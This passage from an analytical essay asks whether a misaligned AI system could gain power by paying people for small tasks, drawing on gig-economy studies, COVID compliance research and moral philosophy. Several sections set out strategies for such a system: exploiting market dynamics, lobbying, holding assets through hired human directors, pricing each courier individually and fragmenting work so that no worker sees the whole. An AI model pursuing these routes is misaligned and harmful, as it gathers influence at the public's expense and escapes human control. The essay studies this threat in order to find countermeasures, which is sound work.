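Several of the processes described in *Gradual Disempowerment* can happen without any AI system planning them. Firms that insist on human oversight lose business to firms that delegate more to AI. Students who expect software to replace accountants train for something else, which later leaves companies with fewer human accountants to hire and more reason to use the software. As more of social and cultural life passes through AI, people lose more by avoiding it.

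A misaligned system could benefit from these processes just by waiting. If human-run shops that compete with its own close for unrelated reasons, suppliers have fewer other customers and the system can bargain harder. It gets the same advantage it had over Ben without first paying anyone like Ana.

The system could also strengthen some of these processes deliberately. If a service becomes more useful as more people join, the system could subsidise the first users and charge later ones more. It could place its warehouses in a small town where its taxes would be a large part of the budget. It could then spend some of its income on lobbying for rules that help it earn more. Kulveit and colleagues point out that tobacco companies used their wealth for decades to influence government policy and public attitudes, and they suggest that AI systems might be better than people at finding such opportunities.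 Much lobbying involves persuasion, and the tobacco campaign was often dishonest, so only part of this strategy would fit a scenario based on payment alone.

Gradual disempowerment happens because AI replaces human work, while the system in the trade scenario still needs to buy it. That need may give people some protection, but any protection would shrink as the system found machines to do the couriers' and electricians' jobs.

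Owning the AI systems may not be enough for people to keep control of what the systems earn. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2025 argument by Beren Millidge that owning capital does not preserve power through rapid technological change. England's landed aristocracy started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats lost it to other people, and many kept their estates, so the example shows that owners can lose influence but not that AI systems would gain it.

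The paper's proposed remedies include taxes on AI-generated revenue, compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, and limits on AI systems owning assets or taking part in markets. It describes these as likely stopgaps, because the more profit they prevent, the more people gain by getting around them. A limit on ownership would face this problem immediately in the trade scenario, where the leases already belong to companies with human directors. To work, the limit would have to cover people who hold assets on an AI system's behalf, including retired accountants paid the going rate for their signatures.

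## What gig platforms show about cooperation bought task by task

Software already buys work from very large numbers of people, one task at a time. On ride and delivery apps such as Uber and DoorDash, workers accept or refuse each job separately and seldom deal with a human manager. The economic models of harmful offers assume that people judge an offer mainly by what it pays them. Research on these apps, and on websites for short online tasks, gives some evidence of whether real people do this and how often they cheat, quit or organise instead.

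### How software manages workers

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, price, rate and end work in place of a human manager. *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviewed the research and described six ways employers use it. The software can recommend actions, restrict others, record what workers do, rate them for it, reward those who comply and replace those who don't.

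Employers had long controlled workers through the pace of an assembly line or through written rules. According to Kellogg and colleagues, software collects more kinds of data than these methods, reacts at once, adjusts as people use it and is harder for them to understand. For example, when a freelancer on the hiring site Upwork typed a word such as "Skype" or "email" into a chat with a client, the site showed her a reminder that she had agreed not to work outside it. If she went 30 days without work, the site hid her profile from clients.

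Software can also divide a large job into pieces that mean little on their own. Many people might each label one photograph, and a program then combines their labels into a dataset for teaching computers to recognise objects. In some online labour markets, workers and clients see each other only as strings of letters and numbers, and workers cannot use the site to talk to one another.

### What Uber drivers know when they accept

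*Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (Rosenblat and Stark, 2016) is a nine-month study of how Uber drivers experienced this kind of management. It draws on about 1,350 items from five online forums and interviews with seven drivers. Drivers who post on forums may have stronger opinions than most, and the details date from 2014 and 2015.

An Uber driver had about 15 seconds to accept a ride, without seeing the destination or the fare. On the minimum fare in Savannah, Georgia, which was $5, Uber took a $1 fee and at least 20% of the remaining $4, leaving the driver at most $3.20 before fuel and other costs. Refusing was risky too, because Uber required drivers to accept a high share of requests, such as 80% or 90%, and could suspend drivers who cancelled unprofitable rides.

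Uber used surge pricing to move drivers around, temporarily raising fares where demand was high. The app showed these places on a coloured map. But the fare depended on where the passenger was, so a driver who drove to an area with fares at 3.5 times the normal rate could receive a request from a neighbouring area at 1.5 times. Sometimes so many drivers arrived that the surge disappeared. The standard advice to newcomers on the forums was not to chase surges.

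Drivers who tried to log off could get a message urging them to stay because demand was very high. Uber also sent messages predicting a busy night, in much the same words it used for demand it had measured. When one driver complained that what was promised as the biggest night of the year was dead, a support worker replied that the forecasts would never be completely accurate. Such messages are persuasion, and some may have been misleading, so payment alone does not explain why drivers kept working.

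Passengers then rated the driver out of five. Drivers needed an average of around 4.6 to stay on the app, so a four-star rating, perhaps meant kindly, counted against them.

Drivers did not know what a ride would pay, but they knew what it was for. A courier in the silent case knows her fee and is unaware of what her deliveries accomplish together. Rosenblat and Stark therefore show that people will tolerate a lot of uncertainty about their own pay, which is only indirect evidence that they would tolerate uncertainty about how their work affects others.

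### Small choices and consent

Lindsey Cameron, who studies management at the Wharton School, drove part-time for three years and never spoke to an Uber employee. Her paper "The Making of the 'Good Bad' Job" (2024) is about why people willingly do work with poor conditions. In *Is Algorithmic Management Too Controlling*, a Knowledge at Wharton interview about the research, she points out that a driver may complete only a dozen rides in a shift but interact with the software more than a hundred times. Many of these interactions involve a small choice, such as whether to take a ride or move to a busier area. Cameron argues that these choices produce consent, by which she means enthusiastic compliance with the rules.

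Some drivers follow every suggestion, hoping it will pay off, while others try to outwit the software. In a second interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Cameron describes a driver who waited outside student dormitories on the day before Thanksgiving and kept declining airport trips until one paid $160 instead of the usual $40. Both kinds of driver stay online, which is one of the company's main aims.

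Cameron calls this a "good bad job" because people find it attractive despite serious problems, such as reduced insurance cover while a driver waits for a ride. Most of the people Cameron spoke to enjoyed the work or at least preferred it to their alternatives, which were often jobs in warehouses or petrol stations. Some drivers were immigrants whose qualifications American employers did not recognise. People with so few options might have accepted the work even without a feeling of choice, and it is hard to tell from interviews whether that feeling mattered. A platform could test this by giving a random group of drivers fewer decisions to make at the same pay and seeing whether more of them quit.

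*Selling the self* (Cameron, Conzon and Lam, 2025) adds a third explanation: platforms draw on stories of self-empowerment and entrepreneurship that continue to attract workers, even though their experience is often very different. The sociologist Michael Burawoy described how American factories in the 1970s won workers' consent by aligning their interests with management's. *Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy* (2026) questions whether AI at work produces consent at all, and argues that algorithmic management has instead brought more surveillance and more opaque decisions.

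An AI system that wanted parcels delivered could use reluctant couriers, who can deliver them as well as enthusiastic ones. Enthusiasm would matter more if somebody asked the couriers to stop. But if platforms recruit partly by telling people that they will be their own boss, payment alone would attract fewer workers than the size of these workforces suggests.

### Pay set for each person

*On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Dubal, 2023) draws on more than eight years of research among Uber and Lyft drivers organising for better conditions, mostly around San Francisco. The term means paying people different hourly wages for broadly similar work, based on formulas that keep changing and use data about location, demand or each person's behaviour. It includes decisions about who gets which job, since a driver without a passenger earns nothing.

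Dubal describes three ways Uber uses pay to influence drivers. The base fare affects whether a driver accepts a ride. Until 2022, drivers in California could calculate it from time and distance, but Uber then replaced it with an upfront amount and did not show them how it was calculated. Surge rates affect where and how long people drive, and one driver reported that drivers in the same area saw different rates. "Quests" are bonuses for completing a set number of rides, such as $50 to $200 for 100 rides in a week. Uber offers them only to some drivers, and the amounts vary.

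A driver called Domingo had completed 95 of the 96 rides he needed for a $100 bonus, then waited 45 minutes in a popular area for the last one. He suspected that the app was sending rides to drivers who were further from their bonuses. Dubal recorded this kind of complaint 28 times between 2020 and 2022. But none of the drivers could see how the app allocated rides, and people are more likely to remember a long wait when $100 depends on it.

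Some evidence goes beyond the drivers' own accounts. WFDD (2023) reported on two brothers who opened their Uber apps in the same room and found nearly identical jobs, with slightly better pay for one of them. This shows that offers can differ, but not that the app had calculated how little each brother would accept. Earnings can also differ even when everyone has the same pay formula. Dubal discusses a study, co-written by Uber's chief economist, in which women earned about 7% less than men although the formula took no account of gender. The study attributed the gap to driving speed, experience, and differences in surge pay and waiting time, whereas Dubal blames the way Uber sets pay.

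*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and Datta, 2025) has the largest dataset, 1.5 million trips by 258 UK drivers, analysed in collaboration with drivers and union organisers. After Uber introduced dynamic pricing, drivers' pay fell, Uber's share rose, and drivers spent more time waiting. Pay also became less predictable and more unequal. These results fit Dubal's account, but prices that change with demand could produce them even if Uber never estimated what any particular driver would accept.

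Kala (2025) compares individually set wages to first-degree price discrimination, in which a seller charges each customer the most that customer would pay. Suppose the lowest fees three couriers would accept for a delivery are $6, $8 and $10. To hire all three at the same fee, an AI system would have to pay $10 each, or $30 in total. If it knew each courier's minimum, it could hire them for $24.

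Paying each person the least they would accept would save the system money, but it would also make the arrangement more fragile, because people would lose almost nothing by refusing. If a courier who would work for $6 receives a common fee of $10, a $1 fine for working for the system would not deter her, since she would still gain $3. If the system paid her exactly $6, the same fine would make her refuse until it raised its offer.

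But that is only true of people who are free to leave. Adil, a refugee supporting a wife and five children, borrowed money for a car after friends showed him what they earned from Uber. He ended up sleeping in the car between shifts and was close to losing it because he could not keep up the payments. Nicole Moore, who started driving for Lyft because of a bad mortgage, earned about $200 a day at first and $150 within two months. Later she struggled to make $100, so she began working an extra day each week. Moore and Adil were in a weak position because of their own debts, whereas Ben, in the example of the three couriers with a shared booking line, received a poor offer because Ana had already signed.

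Some drivers may also have been wrong about whether the work was worth doing. A late 2021 study with Rideshare Drivers United estimated that 55 California drivers earned an average of $6.20 an hour after expenses and lost benefits. Moore, one of the organisation's leaders, told Dubal that none of the 65 drivers who met to discuss the result believed it until they had worked through their own numbers. A small study by a campaigning group needs some caution, but the drivers' surprise matters for the second premise because people may accept an offer in the mistaken belief that it is better than refusing.

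### Paying people to run an unknown program

Driving a passenger home is harmless, so the Uber studies show little about whether small payments can buy harmful acts. *It's All About The Benjamins* (Christin, Egelman and colleagues, 2011) tested this more directly. In September 2010 the researchers advertised a job on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for short online tasks, that offered to pay people to do nothing. Workers had to download a program, run it for an hour and submit the code it displayed at the end. The researchers did not tell them what the program did.

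It was harmless, but the workers had no way of knowing that. An attacker could have used such a program to take over their computers and add them to a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that can send spam or attack websites. The researchers raised the payment each week for five weeks:

| Payment | Viewed the task | Ran the program | Share of viewers who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 291 | 64 | 22% |
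| $0.05 | 272 | 60 | 22% |
| $0.10 | 363 | 73 | 20% |
| $0.50 | 823 | 294 | 36% |
| $1.00 | 1,105 | 474 | 43% |

Even if all 965 people who ran the program had qualified for payment, the total cost would have been about $632. Each download had a 50% chance of being a version that asked for administrator access, which gives a program much more control over a computer. Newer versions of Windows warned users about this request, but the warning had no measurable effect.

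In a follow-up survey of 513 people who had completed the job, about 70% understood that running unknown programs from the site was dangerous. Those paid $0.50 or $1 rated the danger higher than those paid less. Christin and colleagues conclude that higher payments attracted people who were more aware of the danger. The survey left out people who refused the job, so it cannot show how many did so because of the danger.

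The results probably overstate how many people would run a program for a stranger. Participants had clicked through a consent form for a research study, which may have reassured them, although an attacker could have copied such a form. The comparison between pay levels is also imperfect because better-paid tasks attract different people.

Workers discussing the job on forums judged it legitimate because the payments arrived on time and antivirus software flagged nothing. The landlord in the trade scenario rents out a warehouse for a similar reason. Prompt payment is good evidence that a client will pay again, but it doesn't show what the client is doing.

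Much of the harm from a botnet falls on strangers. The people who run botnets try not to disturb the computers they control, so the owners have little reason to object, as Christin and colleagues point out. They even suggest that a "Fair Trade" botnet, which would pay the computers' owners, is possible. As with the 1,000 signatures, each person would gain a little and spread a larger harm over everyone else. The experiment does not show that people would knowingly accept that trade, since the participants were also risking their own computers and may not have thought about anyone else's.

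### Abusive jobs on Freelancer.com

Some clients openly advertise for help with activities that harm others. For *Dirty Jobs* (2011), Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues analysed more than seven years of data from Freelancer.com, where people bid for jobs, and also posted some jobs themselves. Krebs on Security reported that the data covered more than 84,000 jobs, of which 65–70% appeared legitimate. The rest fell mainly into four groups: registering and verifying accounts, selling friends and followers on social networks, manipulating search results, and posting advertisements or sending bulk email. Account fraud and social media manipulation were also among the risky listings on RentAHuman 15 years later.

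These workers probably had a better idea of what they were doing than the people who ran the unknown program. Someone who registers hundreds of accounts for a stranger can usually guess that the website would object. But each job did little harm, and some of the advertised jobs may not have been completed. The study is good evidence that a client can openly look for help with minor abuse for years. It is weaker evidence about serious harm, because people might want much more money to help with that, or refuse.

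### Cheating, quitting and organising

Cheap cooperation can be unreliable. When Christin and colleagues paid a penny, only 59% of the people who started the program ran it for the full hour, and 47% of the payment codes workers submitted were invalid. At $1, 82% ran it for the full hour and 15% of the codes were invalid. An AI system would therefore have to either check cheap work carefully or pay more for better results.

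Workers also pretend to follow instructions. Kellogg and colleagues describe a telecommunications company whose software recommended customers for sales staff to contact, without giving reasons. The staff earned commission and often disagreed with the choices, so they only pretended to comply. The company eventually fired many of them. Uber drivers sometimes cancelled rides while waiting for surge pricing to begin, and at least one was warned that further complaints could get him removed from the app.

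Many gig workers leave. Rosenblat and Stark cite Uber data showing that only slightly more than half of the drivers who joined in 2013 were still active about a year later. Uber counted drivers as active if they had made a single trip in the previous six months, so even this figure overstates how many were still driving regularly. Yet the number of Uber drivers in the United States grew from 160,000 to 400,000 between 2014 and 2015. High turnover costs a company money but hardly threatens it while there are enough new recruits. It would be a bigger problem for an AI system that relied on a few people it could not easily replace, such as the directors who sign its leases.

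Collective action is harder for the software to handle. Drivers were protesting outside Uber's headquarters by 2014, and others brought a class action in California to be recognised as employees. In May 2019 Uber and Lyft drivers in several countries went on strike for part of a day, shortly before Uber went public. At Reagan National Airport near Washington that year, drivers switched off their apps together for a minute or two before flights landed, so the software would register a shortage and raise fares.

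Individually set pay makes this kind of organising harder. Dubal found that drivers who earned less than others often wondered what they were doing wrong, and that the differences in pay set people against each other. Drivers still met at airports, at protests and on forums. The couriers, electricians and hosting firms working for an AI system would have fewer places to meet and much less in common.

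Most of these protests were also about getting a better deal. The drivers at the airport wanted higher fares, and went back online as soon as they got them. If couriers organised in the same way against an AI system, the system could keep their help by paying them more. But if they later learned what the system was trying to do, they would already have a way to agree on a refusal.

### An AI system as the client

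An AI system could divide its work as finely as the platforms do, and its workers would probably see even less of the overall project than a driver, who can at least tell that a passenger has arrived. The workers might also come to depend on the system for their next job, especially if they had borrowed money or given up other work to take the first one.

The retired accountants who become directors of the system's companies could remain responsible for decisions that the system made. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 people who used AI at work in healthcare, finance and management. Bank staff had to explain loan refusals to customers even though software had made the decision, which Lee and colleagues call an "accountability-authority asymmetry". The accountants would have a similar problem, and they would also have legal duties as directors. Accountants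 who understood this might refuse or ask for much higher fees, as Dal Bó's voters do when they expect punishment for voting yes.

An AI system that hired people for tasks would not automatically have a platform's power over pay. Each time a driver accepts or declines a ride, Uber learns more about what pay drivers will accept, while a client who hires a courier once knows almost nothing about how little the courier would have accepted. If the AI system hired people through existing platforms, it would have access to their workers but would generally pay the same prices as other customers.

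The system would also depend on those platforms. Uber has owners and offices, drivers can take it to court, and laws such as the European Union's Platform Work Directive can regulate how it treats them. Any of these platforms, including RentAHuman, could close the system's account and cut it off from thousands of workers at once. The system could avoid this by setting up its own platform, but it would need a registered company with a human director, whom a court could order to shut the platform down.

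## What epidemics show about individual incentives and collective outcomes

Epidemics provide much more evidence than gig work about how people behave when their choices hurt strangers. Someone with a cough who goes to work keeps her pay for the day, and most of the harm falls on the people she infects. Millions of people faced choices like this during the COVID-19 pandemic, and researchers measured how much money, fear, law and trust affected what they did.

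### The vaccination game

Bauch and Earn (2004), in *Vaccination and the theory of games*, modelled parents deciding whether to vaccinate a child. The vaccine carries a small risk, and the risk of not vaccinating depends on what other parents do. If nearly all of them have vaccinated, the disease hardly spreads, and even a very safe vaccine can be more dangerous to the child than going unvaccinated.

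The model uses two numbers. R0 is the number of people that one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. The relative risk, r, is the expected harm from the vaccine divided by the harm from catching the disease. If r is 0.1, getting the vaccine is a tenth as harmful as catching the disease. A parent who cares only about her own child vaccinates if the child's chance of infection without the vaccine is greater than r.

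Tjikundi and Broom (2025), in *The Vaccination Game on Networks*, restate Bauch and Earn's formula for that chance. If parents vaccinate a share p of children, and the vaccine always works, an unvaccinated child's chance of ever catching the disease is:

1 − 1/(R0(1 − p))

When a disease is neither growing nor dying out, each case infects one new person on average. This happens when the share of the population that can still catch it is 1/R0. If a share p of the population is vaccinated, the fraction of unvaccinated people who never catch the disease in the model is 1/(R0(1 − p)).

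Coverage stops rising when the chance of infection has fallen to r, because the next parent would gain nothing by vaccinating. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives:

p = 1 − 1/(R0(1 − r))

The disease dies out only if coverage reaches 1 − 1/R0, and voluntary coverage falls short of that whenever the vaccine carries any risk. If R0 is 5 and r is 0.1, voluntary coverage is about 77.8%, below the 80% needed to stop the disease.

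A gap of about two percentage points in vaccination coverage can raise the average loss by a quarter. Suppose each infection counts as a loss of 1 and each vaccination as a loss of 0.1. At 80% coverage, vaccinated people lose 0.1 and unvaccinated people lose nothing, so the average loss is 0.08. At 77.8%, unvaccinated people have a 10% chance of infection, so everyone has an expected loss of 0.1, the same as if every child were vaccinated.

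The gap also widens quickly as the vaccine becomes riskier, or as parents come to believe that it is. With R0 still at 5:

| Relative risk of the vaccine | Voluntary coverage |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 79.8% |
| 0.1 | 77.8% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.8 or more | 0% |

When the vaccine is safe, selfish parents get quite close to the target because falling coverage lets the disease spread, which makes vaccinating more attractive. The example of the 1,000 signatures had no such corrective effect, so selfish people would have kept signing until nobody was left.

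Self-correction can fail in the vaccination game too. In *Imperfect vaccine can yield multiple Nash equilibria in vaccination games*, Augsburger, Galanthay and colleagues (2023) studied a vaccine that gives only partial protection. If few people have had it, infection is so common that many vaccinated people catch the disease anyway, which makes the vaccine less worth having. When R0 is above about 2.62, coverage that starts too low may therefore fall to zero. The couriers who shared a booking line had a similar problem, since each gained less from staying independent once the others had left.

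Bauch and Earn's model also implies that a vaccine safety scare will lower coverage most for diseases that spread easily, and that coverage will be hard to restore even after the fear eases. Gavi's *Game theory explains why reasonable parents make vaccine choices that fuel outbreaks* applies this reasoning to the largest American measles outbreak in a decade, which began in Texas. In one county, coverage fell in five years from 96% to 81%, well below the roughly 95% needed to stop measles. The article treats the fall as a predictable result of each family's incentives.

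However, free riding by well-informed parents would not explain so large a fall. A threshold of 95% corresponds to an R0 of 20, and at that R0 Bauch and Earn's formula gives voluntary coverage of 81% only if parents think the vaccine is about three-quarters as dangerous as measles. According to Gavi's article, the death rate from measles is 1 in 500 and serious side effects of the vaccine are extraordinarily rare. Many of these parents must have misjudged the risks, or looked only at how rare measles was at the time.

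Some parents are also less selfish than the model assumes. *Prosocial polio vaccination in Israel* reports a telephone survey of 1,015 parents after a 2013 vaccination campaign meant to protect other people. Of the game models the researchers tried, the one that fit best assumed that some parents understood this purpose and gave it weight. *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens*, a 2026 review, finds evidence of free riding but also of the influence of trust, social norms and legal mandates.

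### Lost pay and self-isolation

In *Income assurances are a crucial factor in determining public compliance with self-isolation* (2020), Bodas and Peleg asked Israeli adults whether they would stay in quarantine if a medical official told them to. Each person answered twice, first assuming that the state would make up lost wages and then assuming that it would not.

In late February 2020, when Israel had five confirmed COVID-19 cases, 94% of 563 people surveyed said they would isolate if the state covered their wages. Fewer than 57% said they would isolate without the money. By the third week of March, Israel had 677 cases, and the figures in a new sample of 511 people were 95.5% and 71.4%. Most of those who changed their answer when pay was removed became unsure. In February, only about 11% refused to isolate without pay.

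These figures probably exaggerate the effect of money. People were answering a hypothetical question, and hearing the two versions one after the other would have drawn their attention to the wages. But the difference is large, and it shrank when the danger grew, which suggests that people were weighing the wages against the danger.

In *Public conformism with health regulation is crumbling*, Bodas, Wine and Peleg (2023) tracked responses to the same questions until January 2022. By then only 25% of people had a high level of trust in the health ministry's instructions, compared with about 75% in March 2020. Willingness to isolate without pay had dropped to 38%, and trust was the main predictor of who was still willing. If their pay was covered, 81% would still have complied. Compensation seems to have kept many people willing after they had stopped trusting the ministry, although the variant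 then spreading was also milder than earlier ones.

In the United Kingdom, far fewer people stayed home with symptoms than said they would. Smith, Potts and colleagues (2021), in *Adherence to the test, trace, and isolate system in the UK*, analysed 37 surveys with almost 75,000 responses, collected between March 2020 and January 2021. About 70% of people without symptoms said that they would not leave home if they developed any. Among people who had developed symptoms in the past week, only 20.2% had not been out since. The rules required 10 days at home, so from late October the researchers also asked how soon people had first gone out. By that measure, 42.5% had complied.

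Some of these breaches did little harm. *Intention to adhere to test, trace, and isolate during the COVID‐19 pandemic*, from the same research programme, cites interviews with people who had gone out to exercise but kept away from others.

Money was only one of the reasons people went out. The most common was shopping for groceries or medicine, which 21.5% mentioned, while 15.8% had gone to work. Others thought their symptoms were mild or had passed. People in financial hardship were less likely to have stayed at home the whole time, but Smith and colleagues found no clear link between hardship and compliance with the 10-day rule. The analysis of the 10-day rule covered only about 1,100 responses, so it could have missed a modest effect. Many people may not have known they were supposed to isolate, since only about half could identify the main symptoms of COVID-19.

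### Paying people to get vaccinated

Surveys like these cannot separate the effect of money from other differences between people, but a Swedish trial could because it randomly chose who was offered money. In *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations*, Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues (2021) recruited 8,286 people aged 18 to 49 as the vaccine became available to their age groups. They offered some participants 200 kronor, about $24, to get vaccinated within 30 days, then checked the official vaccination records.

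The offer raised the vaccination rate by 4.2 percentage points, from 71.6%. About one in seven of the people who would otherwise have gone unvaccinated that month got vaccinated because of the offer.

Other participants got encouragement but no money. One group listed four people who would benefit if they had the vaccine, another wrote arguments that might convince somebody else, and another took a quiz about the vaccine's safety and effectiveness. Writing arguments raised the share of people who intended to get vaccinated by 2.7 points, but none of the three exercises had a statistically significant effect on how many people got vaccinated. Taken together, they raised the vaccination rate by 1.2 points, which could have been chance, and the payment raised it significantly more.

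Paying $24 to everyone who got vaccinated cost about $430 per additional vaccination, because most of the money went to people who would have had the vaccine anyway.

Payments appeared much less effective in a German experiment. Sprengholz, Henkel and Betsch (2022), in *Payments and freedoms*, asked 782 unvaccinated people whether they would get vaccinated for various hypothetical sums, up to €10,000. Only sums of €3,250 or more made a statistically significant difference.

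The two results are easier to reconcile if small payments mainly help people who have nothing against the vaccine but haven't got round to it. Many people in the Swedish control group fit this description, since 83.2% said they would get vaccinated within 30 days but only 71.6% did. Asking a hypothetical question cannot identify them, because they have already said yes. *Use of financial incentives to increase adult vaccination coverage*, a 2022 review, similarly found that cash worked better for the undecided than for those who had refused. It also found that gifts, raffles and other rewards had not increased flu vaccination among health workers.

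*Do COVID-19 Vaccination Policies Backfire?*, a 2023 review, found little evidence that paying people to get vaccinated makes the vaccine look dangerous or replaces their wish to protect others, as critics had warned it might. Most of the studies it covered found that incentives either increased vaccination or made no difference.

### Fear, legal orders and punishment

American shops began losing customers in 2020 before the law required anyone to stay away. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) tried to separate the effects of shutdown orders and people's own decisions. According to NBER's summary, *Consumers' Fear of Virus Outweighs Lockdown's Impact on Business*, they used phone data on visits to 2.25 million businesses between 1 March and 16 May to compare businesses in the same local area that were under different legal restrictions because a county or state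 border ran between them.

Individual choices mattered far more than the orders. Visits fell as deaths in the county rose, and customers moved from large, busy shops to quieter ones in the same industry. When states lifted their orders, business recovered only modestly. The orders did shift considerable spending from restaurants and bars to grocers, and from "nonessential" businesses to "essential" ones.

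Most of this is what one would expect from people protecting themselves. Avoiding a crowded shop also protects the other customers, so the phone data cannot show how many people stayed away to protect others.

Fear of the authorities seems to have done much less than fear of the virus to make people follow COVID-19 rules. *Compliance with COVID-19 Mitigation Measures in the United States* (2020), by Benjamin van Rooij and colleagues, surveyed 570 people in 35 states on 3 April 2020. Those who thought punishment more likely or more severe were no more compliant than others, and people who feared the authorities complied less. Compliance depended more on people's practical ability to follow the rules, their opportunities to break them, and their self-control.

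This was a single survey of self-reported behaviour, and the link with fear could run in the other direction, since people who break a rule have more reason to worry about the police. It also measured people's impressions of enforcement at a confusing time. The survey therefore does not contradict the calculation that a guaranteed $60 fine would deter a selfish courier from a $50 delivery, but it does give a reason to doubt that vague threats would work.

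Practical ability mattered even more in Beijing, where distancing was only advice during a local outbreak in 2020. *Situational Voluntary Compliance* (Liu, Reinders Folmer and colleagues, 2023) found that whether people followed the advice depended almost entirely on whether they were able to, and hardly at all on their motives.

*Social distancing in America*, based on surveys from May to July 2020, found a more mixed picture. The personal burden of distancing and the number of others people saw doing it influenced compliance less than some other factors did. Compliance declined over those months, partly because people felt less morally committed to the rules, saw less danger and thought that social norms had changed. Weaker moral commitment would not have reduced compliance if people had cared only about the burden on themselves.

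### Refusal as the counterpart of staying at home

People who cooperate during an epidemic make a sacrifice that helps everyone else, as when someone loses wages by isolating at home. In the trade scenario, people profit from cooperating with the AI system and everyone else is harmed, so the lessons about cooperation in epidemics apply to people who refuse to work for it. A courier who turns down the system's job and gives up the fee is like the person who isolates and loses wages.

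A courier who refuses a delivery for the AI system gets less in return than most people who follow public health advice. A vaccine protects the person who has it, and shoppers who avoided crowds were less likely to fall ill, but refusing the delivery makes the courier no safer from the AI system. She is more like someone who already has the virus and can only protect others by staying in. Fewer than half of the people in that position in the UK isolated for the required time, whereas more than 70% of Swedes who weren't paid to get vaccinated did so within a month. Isolating is much more trouble than having an injection, so comparing these figures doesn't show how much self-protection matters, but the figures give little reason to expect that most couriers would refuse.

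Refusals would probably also start later than the fall in shopping did. Americans could follow the number of deaths in their county and reacted to it. Suppliers to an AI system would have no comparable measure of its influence. In the silent case they would not even know there was something to measure, much as many people in the UK could not name the symptoms that should have kept them at home.

One lesson that does seem to carry over is that making refusal affordable may achieve more than warning people. The Israelis who became unsure about isolating had heard nothing new about the virus between the two questions, only that they would lose their wages. In Sweden, a $24 payment increased vaccination when a quiz about the vaccine did not. A clearer explanation of the danger will not do much to help an electrician who already believes the system is dangerous but needs the fees it pays her to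 cover her rent.

This lesson matters most where refusing is expensive. A courier who turns down one delivery may find another within the hour. But by refusing, a town that gets a large share of its taxes from the system could lose teachers, and a driver with a car loan could lose the car. A promise to replace part of the lost income for a year might change their decision.

The findings on practical ability suggest that money would not always be the right help. People in the UK who went out for groceries needed a delivery more than they needed cash. Similarly, a hosting firm that wants to drop the AI system may be able to afford the loss but need legal permission to cancel its contract without being sued. A courier might need other work she could start the same day.

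Compensating people for refusing work from a misaligned AI would also be harder than compensating people for quarantining in a pandemic. A quarantine order identifies who should be paid, but anyone could claim to have refused a job. Compensating suppliers for ending an existing contract would be easier, because there would be a record of what they had given up. Unlike a virus, the AI could also respond to the compensation by offering a higher fee.

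Epidemics differ most in how many people have to do the right thing. When R0 is 5, an epidemic ends if four people in five are immune. If the system needs 1,000 couriers and can reach 100,000, it would still have 6,000 willing to work if 94% refused, the share of Israelis who would have isolated with pay in February 2020. The same refusal rate among its thirty hosting firms would leave about two. Making refusal affordable is therefore much more promising for landlords, hosting firms, company directors and councils, which the system would struggle to replace, than for people who run errands.

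Suppliers would also need to trust whoever asked them to refuse. In Israel, trust in the health ministry fell by two-thirds in less than two years, and people also became less willing to isolate without compensation. In the trade scenario, the request comes from developers who have just discovered that they were wrong about their own system, so many suppliers might not believe them. Compensation could then matter even more, as it seems to have in Israel by January 2022.

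It would be unwise to estimate how many people would refuse a misaligned AI system's money by asking them, because they lose no money by refusing it on a questionnaire. In both Sweden and the UK, more people said they would do the helpful thing than did it, and the gap was widest for isolation, which demanded the most of them.

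## Whether people refuse when responsibility is divided

Many people will turn down money to avoid taking part in harm, which is the obvious objection to the second premise. In the example of the 1,000 signatures, anyone who cared half as much about strangers' losses as about her own would have refused the $50. But everyone in that example knew exactly how much damage each signature did. A courier in the trade scenario can tell herself that one delivery is too small to matter, or that somebody else would take the job anyway, and she may be partly right.

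### Two excuses

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined both excuses in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). To test the first, Glover imagines 100 bandits who raid a village of 100 people at lunchtime. In one raid, each bandit eats one villager's bowl of 100 beans. In the next, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but no villager can notice the loss caused by any one bandit. If unnoticeable harms didn't matter, the bandits could make the raid innocent by reorganising it. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a share of the hunger.

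Derek Parfit describes a similar case, the "harmless torturers", in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each used to torture one victim, turning up the current on the victim's machine a thousand times until the pain was severe. Now each torturer presses a button that turns up all thousand machines by one imperceptible step. The victims suffer as much as before. Parfit holds that an act that harms no one noticeably can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm.

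Shelly Kagan's "Do I Make a Difference?" (2011) answers the first excuse with probabilities. Suppose the AI system gains influence only when a batch of 100 deliveries is complete, and each completed batch eventually costs other people $10,000. The first 99 deliveries do no harm by themselves. But a courier who doesn't know how many have been made has a 1 in 100 chance of making the last one, so the expected harm from her delivery is $100.

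The second excuse, that someone else would take the job anyway, is harder to answer. Suppose a courier minds a dollar of harm to strangers as much as losing a dollar herself, and refusing a $50 job would prevent $100 of harm if nobody else took it. If there is a 90% chance that someone else will, she gives up $50 to prevent only $10 of harm on average. Leaving aside what the replacement would earn, she should accept the job, as a selfish courier would, whenever the chance of a replacement is above 50%.

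Julia Nefsky argues in "How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference" (2017) that an act can help bring about a result without making a difference by itself, as long as the result might fail to happen partly because too few people act that way. On this view, one of the thirty hosting firms has a reason to drop the AI system, because an attempt to cut it off could fail if too few firms take part. A courier has much less reason to refuse if 100,000 others are willing to work, since no realistic number of refusals would leave the system short of couriers.

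Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) argues that people can be accountable for a collective harm even if their own acts made no difference to it. One of Kutz's examples is the bombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved so many aircraft that no single crew had much effect on the result. Kutz argues that the airmen were still accountable because each intentionally took part in what they did together. On this view, a hosting firm has a reason to close the account once it knows what the system is doing, although the firm could reply that it intends only to rent out servers. A courier in the silent case has no such reason to refuse, because the courier doesn't know that there is anything to take part in.

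### Mice and money

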